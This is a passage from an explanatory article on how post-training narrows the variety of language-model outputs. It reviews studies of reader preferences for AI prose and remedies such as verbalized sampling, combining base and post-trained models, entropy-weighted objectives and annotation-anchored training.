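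He adds that developers aim for the average user, which suppresses quirks. The arithmetic of comparisons supports him. Suppose a third of readers think a strange story is the best they have read all year, and the other two thirds mildly prefer a pleasant one. A comparison records which story a reader prefers but not how strongly, so the pleasant story wins two thirds of the time and the reward gap is $\log 2$. If the two stories start out equally likely, the optimal model at β = 0.2 produces the pleasant one 32 times as often as the strange one.

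The rest of Lambert's case is harder to check because it depends on his judgement of what good writing is. He also thinks companies have little reason to change, since no developer will give up mathematics or coding ability for slightly better prose. He says literary writing would be worse for most of what he uses these models for. A bland default may be right for a product that mostly answers questions, but it is then weak evidence of how well the model could write a story.

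### When readers disagree

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whose taste the default style suits and whether different training data can change that style. They hired 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 prize-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works.

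The writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The paper reports odds ratios, which make the differences look larger than they are, so the table converts them into the share of comparisons that the AI passage won.

| AI passage | Writers, on quality | Writers, on style | General readers, on quality | General readers, on style |
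|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 27% | 29% | 57% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

The trained writers clearly rejected the prompted models' prose, but the general readers mildly preferred it to the writers' own. Whether post-training had given these models a high standard of prose therefore depends on which group judges it. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement score was 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 for the writers. The general readers' average preference is real, but it isn't a standard that many of them share, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn only what their tastes have in common.

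Both groups came to favor GPT-4o's writing after it was fine-tuned on one author's books. GPT-4o had already been through OpenAI's post-training, so the style the writers disliked was a default that training on other examples could replace. The gains were no larger for authors with more text, so an unusually large body of work wasn't needed. A program that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Writers tended to reject the prompted passages that it flagged most confidently. Clichés seem to be part of the reason, since their density accounted for about 16% of that link.

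The two rows of the table aren't perfectly matched, because the first covers three models and 50 authors and the second one model and 30 authors. The fine-tuned models also produced only one passage per author. And the human writers were imitating someone else, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the fine-tuned model to those writers' work in their own voices.

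## Can a model meet a high standard and keep its range?

Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o whose prose trained writers liked, but each copy imitated a single author. It is harder to get answers that are both good and varied from one model. Researchers have tried changing the prompt, the sampling method, the training objective and the training data. Each of these changes can raise measured variety, but adding nonsense can too, so a remedy has to be judged by how varied the answers are at a given quality.

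### Why a higher temperature recovers little

Suppose a post-trained model opens a story one way 98% of the time and another way 2%. At each later step, a thousand implausible tokens have a combined probability of 0.01%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the rarer opening's probability to 7%. But it also increases the implausible tokens' combined probability to 2% per step, so the chance that a 200-token story contains at least one of them goes from 2% to 99%. Raising the temperature increases the smallest probabilities by the largest factor, and most of those belong to bad tokens.

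Experiments support this. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) sampled stories from fine-tuned models at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1. Judged quality fell as the temperature rose, and beyond a certain point the stories stopped becoming more varied. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that high temperatures mostly changed the wording, and that long, poor answers inflated the diversity scores.

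### Asking for several answers

A user can also change the request instead of the model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model for five responses at once, each with a probability, and tell it to sample them at random from the full distribution. In a stricter version, they ask only for responses with a probability below 10%.

"Verbalized Sampling: How to Mitigate Mode Collapse and Unlock LLM Diversity" argues that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request, so it tells a stock joke when asked for a joke about coffee but writes a varied list when asked for a distribution of jokes. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the 50 US states, the averages over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in a public pre-training corpus. But the model writes these probabilities as text, so they may not match the ones it samples from.

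On poems, stories and jokes, the method raised variety in meaning to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level from asking for one answer at a time. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

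Asking for probabilities produced most of the gain on poems and stories, but on jokes, asking for a list without probabilities produced over 90% of the gain.

An outside test, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found less benefit from the probabilities. In its tests, the method did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, adding probabilities to the plain request lowered the share of possible answers that GPT-4o found from 92.8% to 87.2%, but raised it from 92.4% to 93.8% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Moving GPT-4o's plain request from the user's message to the system prompt had a larger effect, lowering its share to 76.3%.

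The effect on quality depends on the model and the version of the prompt. Plain lists and lists with probabilities both lowered the quality of creative writing, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though less in larger models. Quality improved when the larger models reasoned first or gave their lists over several turns. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

The best evidence that this variety is more than noise comes from training other models on it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each kind of prompt. Another model solved the questions, and the researchers fine-tuned three small models on the results. The small models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests before this training.

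| How the questions were requested | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| One at a time | 30.6% |
| Plain list | 34.3% |
| List with probabilities | 36.1% |
| List with probabilities, over several turns | 37.5% |

Random changes to the questions would be unlikely to help in this way.

### Do raters favour familiar text?

Zhang and colleagues developed the method from a theory about why models collapse. They propose that people prefer familiar text, which is easier to read and feels more convincing, and that preference data therefore rewards it. If the starting model's log-probability measures how familiar an answer is, the reward is

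$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + b\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $b$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum under the usual KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+b/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Without the bias, two equally good answers keep their original ratio, but the bias shifts that ratio toward the more common answer. If $b$ equals $\beta$, for example, an answer that was 15 times as common as an equally good one becomes 225 times as common. The theory therefore explains how even perfect training could make the good answers less varied than they were in the starting model.

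To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimated strength of the bias was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using another base model, each plus or minus 0.07.

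This is good evidence that raters prefer more predictable answers, but weaker evidence that they prefer them because they are predictable. Two correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more helpful and easier to predict.

It is also unclear how much collapse a bias of this size would cause, because the estimate uses the log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average over 200 tokens, a strength of 0.57 corresponds to about 0.003 in the formula. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent would then be 1.03, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 is used directly.

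The bias can't be the whole cause either, because much of the loss happens before models train on comparisons. In a test with poems, the variety score of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 fell from 45.4% for its base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning, then to 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss came from fine-tuning. Raters' tastes could explain that part only if they had already shaped the fine-tuning examples, for instance because a preference-tuned model wrote them.

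Asking the same Tülu model for answers with probabilities kept its score at about 30%, or two thirds of the base model's. So a user with the right prompt could still recover much of the lost variety. Springer and colleagues found a similar partial recovery in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Asking for several stories at once made the stories more varied, but still less varied than the base models'.

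### Combining a base model with its post-trained version

Wang and colleagues used the base model as a source of variety. They sampled ten answers to each of a set of open-ended user requests. The base Llama-3-8B model gave about 8.1 different kinds of answer per request, with an average reward score of 1.28. Its post-trained version gave only 2.6 kinds but scored 7.62.

In this method, the base model and the post-trained model write a single answer, and a rule chooses between them at each token. The best rule uses the post-trained model whenever that model's most likely token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, it uses the base model if the base model's most likely token has a probability below a chosen threshold, and the post-trained model if not. A low top probability suggests that the text could reasonably continue in several ways. Raising the threshold lets the base model write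 more of the answer.

To compare methods across many settings, the researchers plotted variety against quality and measured the area under each curve. These are the averages on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts:

| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.142 |
| Post-trained model alone | 0.200 |
| Two post-trained models combined | 0.014 |
| Base and post-trained, chosen at random | 0.451 |
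| Base and post-trained, chosen by the best rule | 0.474 |

Random switching looked almost as good as the best rule, but much of the variety it added was only in wording. On a measure that groups answers by meaning, it produced none of the best combinations of variety and quality. Pairing two post-trained models hardly helped, which suggests that the variety has to come from the base model.

Four annotators then compared the combination with the post-trained model alone, at settings where their automatic scores were about equal (5.85 and 5.93). The annotators judged the combination's answers more varied in 79% of comparisons on one dataset and 64% on another. They also rated its quality higher, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83 on the first dataset and 3.83 against 3.44 on the second.

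This comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. The post-trained model scored 7.62 at its default settings in the earlier test, so matching the scores seems to have required settings that made it worse. The combination is a better way to get variety than degrading the post-trained model, but these ratings don't measure how much quality it loses compared with the post-trained model in normal use.

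When the base model writes more of the text, answers also tend to end too soon. The software can easily detect a short answer and start again. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* replaces the fixed rule with a third model, trained to choose which version should write the next segment. Both methods need access to the base model, so the companies that build commercial systems can use them, but users of most of those systems can't.

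### Rewarding variety during training

GX-Chen and colleagues showed that replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one gives an optimum that keeps more bad answers without evening out the good ones. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* describes a similar trade-off for penalties between the two, where moving towards forward KL may add variety but may also lower performance.

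That paper changes only part of the penalty. Reverse KL consists of two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the model gives answers that the reference model considers unlikely. Multiplying the entropy by a weight $w$ changes the optimum to

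$$\pi_w(y) \propto \left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)^{1/w}$$

This is the ordinary optimum with a temperature of $w$ applied to whole answers instead of tokens. It avoids the build-up of implausible tokens, but it still makes rare bad answers more likely along with rare good ones. In the earlier coding example at $\beta = 0.2$, setting $w$ to 1.2 raises the share of clumsy but correct code from 20% to 22%, and the combined share of wrong and irrelevant answers from 8% to 11%.

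The entropy weight could in principle cancel the raters' bias towards familiar text. If $w = 1 + b/\beta$, the optimum is the same as it would be with unbiased rewards and a penalty of $\beta + b$. To choose this weight, developers would need to know the size of the bias.

In tests on Mistral-7B, raising $w$ from 1 to 1.2 increased the share of distinct word pairs from 63% to 69%. But the researchers were mainly interested in weights below 1, which make the model's output less varied. More entropy lowers scores on tests that count single correct answers, such as GSM8K. At a weight of 0.9, the GSM8K score rose from 26.4% to 28.8%, though the margins on these scores are about 2 points.

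Unlike an entropy term, a reward for differences in meaning can distinguish a new idea from a new wording of an old one, if the measure is good enough. Developers can give this reward to a set of answers as a whole, an approach Wang and colleagues credit to Lanchantin and colleagues' *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025).

A model rewarded for variety can score well by writing nonsense, because random text differs from everything else. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a safeguard against this: the training program gives the reward only when an answer's quality passes a threshold, which it sets for each prompt using an unchanged copy of the model. This is meant to stop the model from switching languages, padding its answers or leaving the subject. The model also learns special tokens that trigger different ways of answering.

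Variety rose by 29.1% on an embedding measure, and performance on general tasks rose by 22.4% over the base model. Ordinary post-training also raises performance over a base model, so the 22.4% gain doesn't establish whether rewarding variety reduced performance. A comparison with the same training without the reward for variety is more informative.

Dierking and colleagues let the developer set the range directly by stating how often each perspective should appear in answers to a contested question. Training then maximises reward while keeping the model near those proportions. In theory, this changes how common each perspective is but not the best distribution of answers within it. In their experiments, the method raised the reward on one pair of values and moved the model's answers on another pair closer to the target. The method works only where the perspectives are known in advance and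 a grading model can recognise them, so it suits a policy question with two sides much better than a request for a story.

Variety can also help during training, because a model learns little from reinforcement learning when its attempts all repeat one solution. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce different kinds of answer through a controllable sampling interface before reinforcement learning begins. The paper reports that this preserved variety during the later training in mathematics and coding, while variety collapsed in models that started from ordinary fine-tuning.

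### Broader data and annotated data

Springer and colleagues tested the effect of narrow fine-tuning data more cleanly than the Olmo 3 comparison could. They fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on about 200,000 simple stories, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on more topics wrote more varied stories. They found the same effect with 8, 12 or 23 personas.

This supports using more varied sources. But in another experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on more examples of the same kind made the output less varied, because the model fitted the examples more closely, including their limited range of subjects.

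Springer and colleagues therefore tried to separate the choice of subject from the way a model answers. If $z$ stands for the subject matter of an answer, their target is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\; Q(y \mid x, z)$$

where the choice of subject, $R$, comes from pre-training and the way of writing about it, $Q$, comes from post-training. They call the method annotation-anchored training, and it works as follows:

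1. Before pre-training, another model adds short tags to each piece of text, such as its topic, its location and the people in it. The new model learns to write the tags and then the text.
2. The fine-tuning examples have tags between the prompt and the answer, but the training program ignores errors in predicting the tags. The model learns to write a good answer for given tags, with hardly any direct training on which tags to choose.
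3. When a user sends a prompt, the model samples tags, writes an answer that fits them, and the software removes the tags.

The table shows the entropy of story features such as genre, setting and the main character's name, where higher means more varied.

| Model size | Ordinary base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Anchored fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
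| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

For the largest model, the method recovered about 85% of the variety that ordinary fine-tuning removed. It needs both the annotated pre-training and the tags at answer time. Without the annotated pre-training, the one-billion-parameter model scored only 7.06, and without the tags, the largest model scored 7.01. A developer therefore can't expect the same result from adding the method to an existing base model.

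The measured loss of ability was small. Average scores on nine knowledge and reasoning tests differed by at most about 1.4 points in either direction at any model size. The anchored models' stories were also more varied than ordinary fine-tuned models' stories of the same judged quality.

There are reasons to be cautious about the stories. The same Qwen model wrote the tags, labelled the stories for variety and judged their quality. The labels also covered some features that the tags control, such as location. One anchored story in the paper describes rising crime, a decline in medicine and a time when "the cities grew strange". It is less predictable than the ordinary model's story about a girl named Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean, but it is hardly coherent. Models this small often write badly, so a larger one might make better use of an unusual subject.

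Springer and colleagues suggest that tags could describe the strategy or key idea of a mathematical proof, which would preserve different methods rather than different settings. They leave this to future work.

### Results at larger scale

Verbalized Sampling has the strongest evidence from deployed models, since it tested its method on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and other systems in use in 2025. The experiments that combined models word by word used pairs of models with seven or eight billion parameters. The annotated models were smaller still, and their post-training stopped at fine-tuning, so it isn't known whether preference tuning would narrow their range again.

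In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the pattern reversed after post-training. Springer and colleagues think larger models lose more variety because they fit narrow fine-tuning data more closely. Their method recovered 73% of the lost variety at 0.6 billion parameters, 56% at one billion and 85% at 2.5 billion. These results are too uneven to extend to models hundreds of times larger.
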